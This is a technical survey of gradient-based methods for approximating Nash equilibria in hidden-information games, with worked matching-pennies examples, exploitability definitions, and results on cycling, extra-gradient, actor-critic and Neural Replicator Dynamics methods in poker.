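# Gradient-Based Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Games with Hidden Information, Measured by Exploitability

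## Games with hidden information and how distance from equilibrium is measured

A game has hidden information (game theorists say imperfect information) when a player must act without knowing everything that bears on the outcome. Poker players do not see each other's cards, and in Stratego, a board game between two armies, each side conceals the ranks of its pieces. Information is also hidden when two players choose at the same moment, since neither knows the other's choice. Good play in such games usually involves some randomness. Opponents learn to fold against a poker player who bets only on strong hands and to call one who bluffs at every chance, so it is better to bluff at some rate in between. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can profit by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium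 policy guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does.

Linear programming finds exact equilibria in small games but does not scale to very large ones. One family of methods for larger games starts from some policy, often a neural network, and improves it by gradient steps, which are small changes in the direction that raises the player's expected payoff. A policy's distance from equilibrium is usually measured by exploitability, which is how much an opponent who knows the policy can gain by playing the best response to it. Wins against other programs are a poor measure because in these games A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

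### The game and its tree

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, usually describe such a game as a partially observable stochastic game. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave an exact algorithm for this model. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, use a compact two-player version, which consists of

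- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition function, which gives the next state from the current state and action;
- an observation function, which gives what a player sees of a state;
- a reward function for each player, with one player's reward always the negative of the other's;
- a horizon, the number of steps after which the game ends.

The condition on the rewards makes the game two-player zero-sum: whatever one side gains the other loses.

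A player chooses actions based on an information state, the full record of their own observations and actions so far, without seeing the state of the game itself. In poker, this record holds the player's own cards, the cards on the table and every bet. If two states of the game leave a player with the same record, the player cannot tell them apart and must use the same strategy in both.

Game theorists draw a game with hidden information as a tree. Play starts at the root, each branch is a player's action or a chance event such as a deal, and each leaf gives the payoffs. Information sets represent the hidden information by grouping nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. In matching pennies with a hidden coin, player 1 lays a coin heads or tails up and covers it, and player 2 then lays a second coin without looking. Player 2 has two nodes in the same information set, one for each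 side of the covered coin.

Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, proved that the two descriptions match. Their construction unrolls the stochastic game into a tree whose nodes are histories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions since the start. All histories that give a player the same information state go into one information set. Where players move at once, the construction makes them move in turn and hides the earlier choice from the later mover, so matching pennies is the same game whether the players choose simultaneously or one goes first and covers the coin. They also proved the converse, from trees to stochastic games, provided that players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget anything they saw or did, and can keep track of time. Kovařík and colleagues argue that every real game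 against people meets both conditions, so results proved in one description carry over to the other. However, the classical tree records what each player knows only at that player's own turns, so it loses the distinction between public and private information, which modern poker programs rely on when they search ahead.

### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A policy $\pi_i$ gives player $i$ a probability for each action at each of their information states. A player could instead draw one complete plan at random before the game starts and follow it throughout. By Kuhn's theorem, which *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) restates, every probability distribution over complete plans has an equivalent policy under perfect recall.

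Write $v_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff when everyone follows the set of policies $\pi$. A best response is a policy that earns player $i$ the most against the others' policies, held fixed. The amount by which a best response improves on the current policy is the player's deviation gain,

$$\delta_i = v_i(b_i, \pi_{-i}) - v_i(\pi),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies and $b_i$ for a best response to them. At a Nash equilibrium every deviation gain is zero, and at an ε-Nash equilibrium none exceeds ε. Two-player zero-sum games also have a value, the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and to which player 2 can hold them. With three or more players that guarantee disappears, and an equilibrium promises only that nobody gains by changing policy alone.

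### Three conventions for exploitability

In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The game's value is 0, and at its only equilibrium each player chooses heads with probability 0.5. Suppose instead that player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.7 and player 2 with probability 0.6. The coins match with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so player 1 expects 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 and player 2 expects −0.08.

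Player 1's best response to an opponent who favours heads is to lay heads every time. That earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a gain of 0.12. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so the best response to player 1's 0.7 is to lay tails every time. That earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, a gain of 0.48 over the present −0.08. Three summaries of these two gains are in use:

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
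| Sum of gains (NashConv) | $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ | 0.6 |
| Mean gain | $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ | 0.3 |
| Largest gain | $\max(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ | 0.48 |

Each is zero at an equilibrium and only there, and published papers call all three exploitability. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, use the name for the sum. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use it for the mean, which they interpret as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. Maidment and colleagues also use the mean, as do Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium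 Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, uses the largest gain. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, call the sum NashConv and use exploitability only for a single player's policy.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) measures a single policy by how much more a best-responding opponent earns against it than at equilibrium. In the example, player 1's policy scores 0.4 and player 2's scores 0.2. These add up to 0.6, the same as NashConv, because the 0.08 that player 1 currently wins from player 2 lowers player 1's deviation gain and raises player 2's by the same amount. Ganzfried starts from the single-policy definition, under which the pair would score 0.4, and then generalises to the largest deviation gain, which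 is 0.48 because the 0.08 does not cancel in a maximum. The two definitions agree at equilibrium but can differ elsewhere.

For two players the sum is always twice the mean, so both measures rank any two pairs of policies the same way, and comparing results across papers only requires adjusting for the factor of two. The maximum lies between the mean and the sum and can change the ranking. For example, gains of 0.3 and 0.3 have the same sum as gains of 0.12 and 0.48 but a much lower maximum. All of these measures are in the game's payoff units. In matching pennies the mean is at most 1, which it reaches when each player always plays the same side of their coin. From here on, "exploitability" refers to the mean unless stated otherwise.

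### Finding a best response in one backward pass

To compute a best response in a game with several moves, one works through the game tree from the leaves to the root. A small example is the game that Sokota and colleagues call rigged matching pennies. The red player first decides in secret whether the game will be fair or rigged. The blue player, who does not know which, either opts out, and both get 0, or stays in and lays a coin. If the game is rigged, red wins 1 whatever blue's coin shows. If it is fair, red lays a coin without seeing blue's. Blue wins 1 from red if the coins match, and red wins 1 from blue if they differ.

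Suppose blue lays heads with probability 0.5, lays tails with probability 0.2 and opts out with probability 0.3. Because blue's policy is fixed, red can treat blue's choice as a chance event with these probabilities, which leaves a decision problem for one player. *Easy as ABCs* (D'Amico-Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains this reduction for games in general. The pass then takes two steps.

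1. Start at red's later information state, where the game is fair and blue has stayed in. It contains two nodes, one in which blue laid heads (weight 0.5) and one in which blue laid tails (weight 0.2). Heads earns red 0.5 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.3 and tails earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.3. Keep tails and pass 0.3 up the tree.
2. At the root, choosing a fair game is worth that 0.3, since blue's opting out adds nothing. Rigging is worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Keep rigging.

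Red's best response is to rig the game, for 0.7 on average.

Red must sum over the nodes in an information state before choosing an action. If red picked the better action at each node separately, a fair game would also seem to be worth 0.7, but red could get that value only by seeing blue's coin. Working from the bottom up is valid because of perfect recall. All nodes in an information state share the same earlier choices by red, so red's own probabilities scale every node equally and cannot change which action is best. Red's best response never needs to be random, because a weighted average of the action totals cannot exceed the largest of them.

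Computing the exact exploitability of a pair of policies takes one pass through the game tree per player, visiting every leaf. Stratego's tree has about 10^535 nodes, too many to traverse, so for games of that size researchers train an opponent to estimate exploitability.

### Why positions cannot be solved one at a time

In chess the best move in a position does not depend on how the players got there, so a program can in principle work back from the end of the game and solve each position once. The pass above also ran backwards, but it needed blue's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 to determine red's later choice. Sokota and colleagues call this the backward dependence problem and show it in an even smaller game, a cooperative matching pennies in which the second player tries to match the first player's unseen coin. The second player's best action is worth max(*p*, 1 − *p*), where *p* is the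 probability that the first player chose heads, and the position itself does not determine *p*.

Solving a position under the beliefs that follow from an assumed opponent policy can produce a highly exploitable strategy, even when the assumed policy is an equilibrium one. Kubicek and colleagues give the example of a matching pennies game in which player 2 moves first, unseen, and player 1 earns 1 for two heads, 2 for two tails and nothing for a mismatch. At equilibrium both players choose heads with probability 2/3. If player 1 assumes that player 2 does this, heads earns 2/3 and tails earns 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so every policy looks optimal, including always playing tails. But a player 2 who learns that player 1 always plays tails will always play heads, and player 1's payoff drops from 2/3 to 0. Only the equilibrium mixture guarantees player 1 a payoff of 2/3, and solving the position under fixed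 beliefs gives no reason to choose it.

Rigged matching pennies shows how large the damage can be. Sokota and colleagues consider a version in which the players publicly announce their policies as they go. The announcements supply the missing probabilities, so every position has a definite value again. In one equilibrium of this version, red announces a fair game, and blue stays in and mixes heads and tails evenly. Red is then indifferent between heads and tails, and always lays heads. Neither player has a reason to deviate, because blue would opt out on hearing that the game might be rigged, and red would switch to tails on hearing that blue leaned towards heads.

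Without the announcements, the same policies become exploitable. Red can rig the game in secret and earn 1 against a blue player who never opts out. Blue can lay heads every time and earn 1 against a red player who always lays heads in a fair game. The two policies earn 0 against each other, so each player gains 1 by deviating. NashConv is therefore 2 and exploitability is 1, the maximum for a game with payoffs between −1 and 1. In an equilibrium of the original game, blue always opts out. Red has several policies that keep blue out, one of which is to rig the game every time and lay heads or tails with equal probability.

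A player's best strategy at one point in a game can also depend on payoffs elsewhere in the game, even payoffs that the players have already passed up. In the Coin Toss game from *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, player 1 sees a coin flip and either sells the coin or plays on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 must guess the side. Player 2 does best to guess heads a quarter of the time under one set of selling prices and three quarters of the time under another, although the prices no longer affect the payoffs once player 1 has declined to sell.

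Poker search programs handle this with a gadget. Before the position they are solving, they add an imaginary choice that lets the opponent leave for a fixed payoff, which keeps the solution from depending on one guess about the opponent's past. Sokota and colleagues instead penalise straying from a reference policy. They show that this penalty makes the equilibrium of every position unique, and that the mismatch between the announced game and the original one then disappears. The solution is an equilibrium of the penalised game, and a small enough penalty brings it as close to a true equilibrium as desired.

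### Action values and the policy gradient

Gradient methods give player $i$'s policy adjustable parameters $\theta_i$, such as the weights of a neural network, and ask how the player's payoff changes with them. Lockhart and colleagues state the answer as

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} v_i = \sum_{s} \eta(s) \sum_a \nabla_{\theta_i}\pi_i(s,a)\, q_i(s,a).$$

The outer sum runs over player $i$'s information states, and $\eta(s)$ is the probability that play reaches $s$ when everyone follows their current policy. The inner sum multiplies the change in each action's probability by that action's Q-value $q_i(s,a)$, which is player $i$'s average payoff after reaching $s$, taking $a$ and then following the current policy. In the matching pennies example, player 1's Q-values are 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails, so player 1's payoff rises at a rate of 0.4 as the probability of heads increases. Player 2's Q-values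 are −0.4 and 0.4, which gives a rate of −0.8, so the gradient pushes player 2 towards tails, twice as strongly. A learning program can estimate the gradient without evaluating the sum, by averaging over many games, because play reaches each information state $s$ with probability $\eta(s)$. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, point out that this still works with hidden information and other players, so long as the program uses complete returns from finished games.

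Much of the older work on these games uses counterfactual values instead. Both quantities add up the payoff of an action over the nodes of an information state, and both weight each node by the probability that the opponent and chance bring play there. The Q-value then divides by the total weight, which turns the weights into beliefs about where the player is. The counterfactual value leaves them as they are:

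$$q^c_i(s,a) = \Big(\sum_{h \in s} \eta_{-i}(h)\Big)\, q_i(s,a),$$

where $h$ runs over the histories in $s$ and $\eta_{-i}(h)$ is the contribution of everyone except player $i$ to the probability of reaching $h$. The backward pass has already produced an example. At red's later information state, tails had a counterfactual value of 0.3. Blue stays in with probability 0.7, so the Q-value is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

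The two kinds of value rank actions identically within an information state, since they differ by a common factor. Across information states, they give different weight to situations that the opponent rarely allows. Substituting one into the other shows that the policy gradient amounts to counterfactual values multiplied by the player's own probability of reaching $s$. If red rigs nine games out of ten, the gradient on red's later choice of coin shrinks to a tenth, so red learns slowly there, while an algorithm that works directly on counterfactual values uses the full 0.3.

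Q-values are much easier to estimate than counterfactual values because a program can average the payoffs that followed each visit. To estimate counterfactual values from sampled games, it usually has to divide by the probability of the sample. Liu and colleagues note that single estimates can then become as large as the size of the game, which makes it hard to train a neural network on them.

### Why payoffs are linear in the sequence form

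Let red choose a fair game with probability *f* and, in a fair game, lay heads with probability *h*. Against the same blue policy as before, red's expected payoff is

$$0.7(1-f) + f\,[-0.3h + 0.3(1-h)] = 0.7 - 0.4f - 0.6fh.$$

The product *fh* appears because the last payoff counts only if red makes both choices. In a longer game, each product includes the probability of every move a player makes on the way to a leaf, and the payoff as a function of action probabilities can be neither convex nor concave. Much of standard optimisation theory then does not apply.

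The sequence form removes the products by a change of variables. It describes a policy by giving each sequence of the player's own actions a weight, which is the probability that the player contributes to that sequence. Red has four sequences: rig, with weight 1 − *f*; fair, with weight *f*; fair then heads, with weight *fh*; and fair then tails, with weight *f*(1 − *h*). The payoff is linear in these weights. It equals 0.7 times the weight of "rig", minus 0.3 times that of "fair then heads", plus 0.3 times that of "fair then tails". The weights must also satisfy linear conditions: none is negative, "rig" and "fair" sum to 1, and the two continuations of "fair" sum to the weight of "fair".

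*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) uses this contrast to extend results from one-move games to trees. With two players, the expected payoff is $x^\top A y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the players' sequence-form vectors and the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs weighted by chance. This payoff is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. A best response can therefore be computed by linear programming, as Ganzfried does, and an equilibrium can be computed the same way if the game is zero-sum.

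The meaning of an average of policies also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose red's first policy plays fair and lays heads (*f* = 1, *h* = 1), which earns −0.3, and the second rigs the game, with tails as the unused later choice (*f* = 0, *h* = 0), which earns 0.7. Averaging the action probabilities gives *f* = *h* = 0.5 and a payoff of 0.35. Averaging the sequence forms gives half "rig" and half "fair then heads", with a payoff of 0.2, halfway between the payoffs of the two policies. Algorithms need the sequence-form average, which matches a player who picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each game and follows it to the end. Neural networks, however, produce action probabilities, and the guarantees that Kubicek and colleagues prove for their regularised method hold in the sequence form, not for the networks they train.

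### Three older algorithms

Researchers usually compare gradient methods with three older algorithms, whose convergence guarantees apply to an average or mixture of past policies, not to the latest policy.

In fictitious play, introduced in 1951, each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. The average policies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, though often slowly.

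Double oracle (2003) keeps a list of policies for each player, finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists, and then adds to each list a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. The exploitability of these equilibria falls to zero as the lists grow, but every round requires a full best-response computation.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), from 2007, measures how much better each action at each information state would have done than the current policy, using counterfactual values. It keeps a running total of these differences and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. Its average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. Techniques based on CFR produced the first programs to beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em.

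## Matching pennies: why players who follow their own gradients go in circles

In matching pennies, player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ, so each player's better choice depends on which side the other favours. When player 2 favours heads, player 1 gains by moving towards heads. Once player 1 favours heads, player 2 gains by moving towards tails, and player 1 then has to follow. If both adjust in small steps, their policies move around the equilibrium. Each policy is a single probability, so the path can be worked out exactly.

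### Simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards

Let *x* be twice player 1's probability of heads, minus one, and let *y* be the same for player 2. Both run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and the equilibrium is the point (0, 0). Player 1's expected payoff is *xy* and player 2's is −*xy*. Player 1's payoff therefore changes with *x* at rate *y*, and player 2's changes with *y* at rate −*x*. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment,

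$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta x_t.$$

Squaring both and adding them makes the cross terms $2\eta x_t y_t$ cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η², whatever the starting point. Simultaneous gradient steps also diverge at any step size in any unconstrained game with payoff $x^\top B y$, according to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021).

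The policies from the previous section, which play heads with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, correspond to the point (0.4, 0.2). With η = 0.1, the next point is (0.42, 0.16), and the squared distance from the origin rises from 0.200 to 0.202. But exploitability falls from 0.30 to 0.29. It equals (|*x*| + |*y*|)/2, because a best response earns |*y*| for player 1 and |*x*| for player 2.

The two measures disagree because exploitability varies along a circle around the equilibrium. At distance *r* it is *r*/2 where one player mixes evenly and about 0.71*r* where both deviate equally from even mixing. If the players circle at a constant distance, exploitability rises and falls four times per turn, and its peaks are about 40% higher than its lows. A single reading is therefore of little use, and a short stretch of falling exploitability can look like progress, so only the trend over whole turns is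 informative.

In the example a turn takes 63 steps. After the first turn the players are at about (0.55, 0.28), with an exploitability of 0.41. After 162 steps their distance from equilibrium exceeds 1, and soon afterwards one policy reaches the limit of −1 or 1 and the program has to clip it. A clipped point has a coordinate at −1 or 1, so the distance never drops below 1 again. Exploitability stays at 0.5 or more for the rest of training.

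Updating in turn helps a little. If player 2 responds to player 1's new policy instead of the old one, the quantity *x*² + *y*² + η*xy* stays constant, so the players move around a fixed ellipse without converging to the equilibrium.

### Recurrence and chaos

Smaller steps slow the spiral because the growth per step depends on η². In the continuous-time limit, the squared distance changes at rate 2*xy* − 2*xy* = 0, so the players move in a circle.

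Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a much more general version for the follow-the-regularised-leader family of algorithms. Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far and plays the policy that maximises the expected total minus a penalty that depends only on the policy. The best-known member, multiplicative weights (or Hedge), uses an entropy penalty, which favours even mixtures. It plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. The totals keep growing while the penalty does not, so the penalty only smooths how the policy moves. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, the continuous-time version is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the two players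 use different penalties.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended the result to games with hidden information, where each information state has its own totals of counterfactual values. They first show that the motion preserves volume, because the totals at an information state change at a rate that does not depend on the policy at that state. A cloud of starting points can therefore stretch and bend but cannot shrink to a point, so an equilibrium that uses every action cannot attract the policies around it. They then show that the trajectories stay bounded, and bounded motion that preserves volume is recurrent.

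The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability at every information state. Poker has no such equilibrium, because nobody should fold the best possible hand. The theorem therefore does not apply to poker, but it does rule out a general proof that these dynamics converge in games with hidden information.

Real algorithms take discrete steps, which makes matters worse. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, studied multiplicative weights with a constant step size ε. They followed a small set of starting points through the space of accumulated payoffs and measured its volume. In every two-player zero-sum game except trivial ones, where each player has an action that is always best, the volume grows exponentially for as long as no action's probability drops below a fixed floor. In matching pennies, their formula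 gives a growth factor per step of about

$$1 + \epsilon^2(1-x^2)(1-y^2).$$

Since the volume of the set grows exponentially, points that start close together end up far apart. Cheung and Piliouras prove that a tiny difference between two starting points doubles in time at most of order 1/ε², which makes the system chaotic in the technical sense. It also follows that every starting point has another arbitrarily close to it from which some action's probability eventually drops below the floor. The result holds when players use different algorithms from the same family, or step sizes that shrink slowly.

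### Why the average converges when the last policy does not

The gradient steps above can be rearranged to give $y_t = (x_{t+1} - x_t)/\eta$. Summing over *T* steps cancels everything except the two ends, so the average of *y* is

$$\bar{y} = \frac{x_T - x_0}{\eta T}.$$

As long as *x* stays between −1 and 1, the numerator is at most 2 and the average shrinks towards zero, its equilibrium value. The same argument works for the average of *x*. After the 63 steps of the example's first turn, the latest policies have an exploitability of 0.41, while the averages are about −0.012 and 0.023, which gives an exploitability of 0.018.

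The general argument uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single policy in hindsight. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the NashConv of the average policies equals the sum of the players' regrets divided by *T*. This holds because the players' actual earnings cancel in a zero-sum game and, since payoffs are linear, the remaining terms are what best responses would earn against the average policies. So if both players' regret grows more slowly than *T*, their average policies converge to equilibrium. Good algorithms keep regret to order √*T* against any opponent, so the NashConv of the average policies falls at least as fast as 1/√*T*.

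The last iterate can remain as exploitable as possible even as the average approaches equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of fictitious play in matching pennies. Each policy in the sequence always plays one side of the coin and has an exploitability of 1, while the exploitability of the average goes to zero.

Neural networks are harder to average than tables of probabilities, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies. In games with several moves, the policies also have to be averaged in sequence form. A program can store every past network and pick one at random for each game, or it can record past play and train another network to imitate it. Neural fictitious self-play, a 2016 method that uses networks to approximate fictitious play, takes the second approach. According to Perolat and colleagues, it kept two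 data sets, 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game.

Cai and colleagues avoid the problem in one-move games by having both players play their running averages. Because payoffs are linear, each player can use subtraction to recover what the underlying policies would have earned, then feed that to the original algorithm. The original algorithm's average iterate becomes the new algorithm's last iterate, and its NashConv falls as 1/*T*. In large games the difficulty remains, because a neural network would still have to represent the average.

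### Extra-gradient and optimistic steps

Each player in the circle reacts to where the opponent is now, although the opponent is about to move. An extra-gradient step corrects for this by looking ahead. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from the original point. From (0.4, 0.2) the trial point is (0.42, 0.16), as before. The actual step goes to

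$$(0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.16,\; 0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.42) = (0.416,\; 0.158),$$

and the squared distance falls from 0.2000 to 0.1980. In general, a step multiplies it by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any η below 1. At η = 0.1 the squared distance halves about every 70 steps, so the players spiral inwards.

Extra-gradient needs two gradients per step. Optimistic gradient steps need only one, because they use the previous gradient as a prediction of the next one, as *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) explains. Player 1's update becomes

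$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta(2y_t - y_{t-1}),$$

and player 2's changes in the same way. If the players have just moved from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.42, 0.16), the next point is (0.432, 0.116). The squared distance falls from 0.2020 to 0.2001, where a plain step would have raised it to 0.2040. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022) proves that in unconstrained zero-sum games the method converges to the equilibrium nearest the starting point, provided that an equilibrium exists.

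The damping is weak, because it is of order η² per step while the rotation is of order η. Cai and colleagues review the known convergence rates. For both methods, the NashConv of the last iterate provably falls at least as fast as 1/√*T*, and no faster rate holds across all games. On a particular game the optimistic method converges faster, with its error shrinking by a constant factor per step, but that factor depends on the game and can be very close to 1. Adding the same correction to multiplicative weights gives an average that converges quickly, but in some games the last iterate takes arbitrarily long to come close to an equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) also observes that fast guarantees for the last iterate depend on specific structure.

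These rates also assume that players see the exact payoff of every action. When they see only the payoffs of the actions they played, the best rate that Cai and colleagues prove is roughly $T^{-1/5}$. At that rate, halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many at a rate of 1/*T*. For noisy gradients, *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) combines extra-gradient with averaging that restarts periodically, so it still uses some of the averaging that look-ahead steps were meant to avoid.

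Look-ahead methods work in small games with several moves. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) builds extra-gradient and single-gradient versions of regret matching, the update rule in CFR, and runs them at every information state of Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one bet. The last iterates of both versions converge to within rounding error. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) instead proves that the last iterate converges in game trees under Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an older model of learning, with no added penalty. The methods in both papers update each information state separately.

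### Actor-critic methods in small poker games, 2018

Despite the cycling, Srinivasan and colleagues applied policy gradients with neural networks to poker in 2018 and watched the exploitability of the latest policy go down. Their methods are actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) holds the policy and another (the critic) estimates Q-values. The updates use the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value under the current policy:

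$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(s,b)\,q(s,b).$$

Apart from a scale factor, this is the regret that CFR accumulates. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore tried updates that resemble CFR, which responds only to positive regret. Writing $z^+$ for the larger of *z* and 0, the three rules are:

- Q-based policy gradient (QPG), the ordinary policy gradient summed over all actions, which moves the parameters along $\sum_a \nabla\pi(s,a)\,A(s,a)$;
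- regret policy gradient (RPG), which reduces the total positive advantage $\sum_a A(s,a)^+$ by gradient descent;
- regret matching policy gradient (RMPG), which moves along $\sum_a \nabla\pi(s,a)\,A(s,a)^+$ and so ignores actions that do worse than average.

RPG turns out to be QPG multiplied by the number of actions with positive advantage. With two actions the rules are identical.

Srinivasan and colleagues plotted RPG's paths on matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and a biased version of rock-paper-scissors. In all three games, the current policies cycled and the average policies converged to the equilibrium. They then trained networks on Kuhn poker and on Leduc poker, which has six cards, two betting rounds and one public card. For comparison, they ran neural fictitious self-play and A2C, a standard actor-critic method whose critic estimates the value of a situation instead of the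 value of each action.

In two-player Leduc, NashConv fell faster for all three new rules than for A2C, though RMPG seemed to level off. Neural fictitious self-play improved faster at first, but the new rules later caught up. The comparison favoured neural fictitious self-play in one respect, because the plots show its average policy but the latest policies of the other methods. Against fixed opponents produced by 500 iterations of CFR, QPG and RPG eventually won more than neural fictitious self-play.

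These policies were still some way from equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues later reported that the best algorithms in *OpenSpiel* (2019), a public library of games and learning algorithms, did not get NashConv below 0.2 in Leduc. That is an exploitability of 0.1 chips per game, in which each player starts by putting in one chip.

The corrected regret bounds for these updates with tabular policies don't guarantee convergence, even for the average, because they include a term that grows in proportion to the number of iterations. Srinivasan and colleagues added this term in a corrected version of their paper. The original theorems, which omitted it, had seemed to explain the curves. The mistake was in how they weighted information states. The player's own probability of reaching a state scales the policy gradient there, and this probability changes during training. If it is high when regret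 is negative and low when regret is positive, the weighted total can stay small while the true regret keeps growing.

Perolat and colleagues suggest that the curves may also have fallen because Srinivasan and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which pulls each policy towards an even mixture. Srinivasan and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 0.2 and found 0.1 best in every game, and a bonus of that size may have been enough to stop the cycling. Perolat and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, describe as the remedy that has worked. This explanation would also fit the later finding by Rudolph and colleagues that ordinary policy gradient methods do well with hidden information when properly tuned.

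### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Policy gradient has another weakness in games, which is that it is slow to return to an action it has almost abandoned. Networks usually output a number for each action, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write out what the policy gradient does to the logit *y*(*a*) in a one-move game:

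$$y(a) \leftarrow y(a) + \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a).$$

The factor π(*a*) comes from differentiating the softmax. For an action with probability 0.01 and advantage 1, a step of size 0.1 raises the logit by 0.001 with the factor and by 0.1 without it. If the other logits stay fixed, the action's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.01001 with the factor and to about 0.011 without it.

In a fixed environment, a bad action usually stays bad, but in a game its value can recover as soon as the opponent changes policy. Hennes and colleagues show how this can hurt a player learning matching pennies against a scripted opponent that plays heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The player wants to match and sees the payoff of every action after each round. With softmax policy gradient, regret grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always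 loses, regret grew linearly. The regret of multiplicative weights stayed constant in the same test.

By the time the opponent switches, the player almost always plays heads. The logit for tails rises slowly because tails has a low probability. The logit for heads falls slowly because the player's average payoff is nearly the payoff of heads, so the advantage of heads is close to zero.

Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) removes the factor by differentiating the logits instead of the probabilities:

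$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, y(s,a)\,A(s,a).$$

NeuRD is named after replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which the share of a population playing an action grows in proportion to the action's advantage. In a one-move game with tabular logits, NeuRD is exactly multiplicative weights, so the instability that Cheung and Piliouras proved applies to it, and its latest policy does not settle in matching pennies.

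Its guarantee is for the average. Hennes and colleagues prove that if NeuRD with tabular logits replaces the usual update rule inside CFR, each player's regret after *T* iterations is at most

$$|S_i|\,\Delta\sqrt{2T\ln|A|},$$

where $|S_i|$ is the number of the player's information states, Δ the range of payoffs and $|A|$ the largest number of actions at any state. This version weights each update by the opponent's probability of reaching the state and leaves out the player's own, which avoids the flaw in the 2018 theorems. The bound is loose. In Kuhn poker, with six information states per player and payoffs from −2 to 2, it would take about eight million iterations to guarantee an exploitability of 0.01.

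When a program estimates advantages from sampled actions, an unbiased estimate divides the observed payoff by the probability of the action. In softmax policy gradient, the factor π(*a*) cancels that division. NeuRD removes the factor, so the division remains and raises the variance, as Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. In the example, the action comes up once in a hundred rounds, and its logit then jumps by 0.1/0.01 = 10. Their modified estimates give an update between those of the two algorithms. Hennes and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by using a critic that supplies a value for every action.

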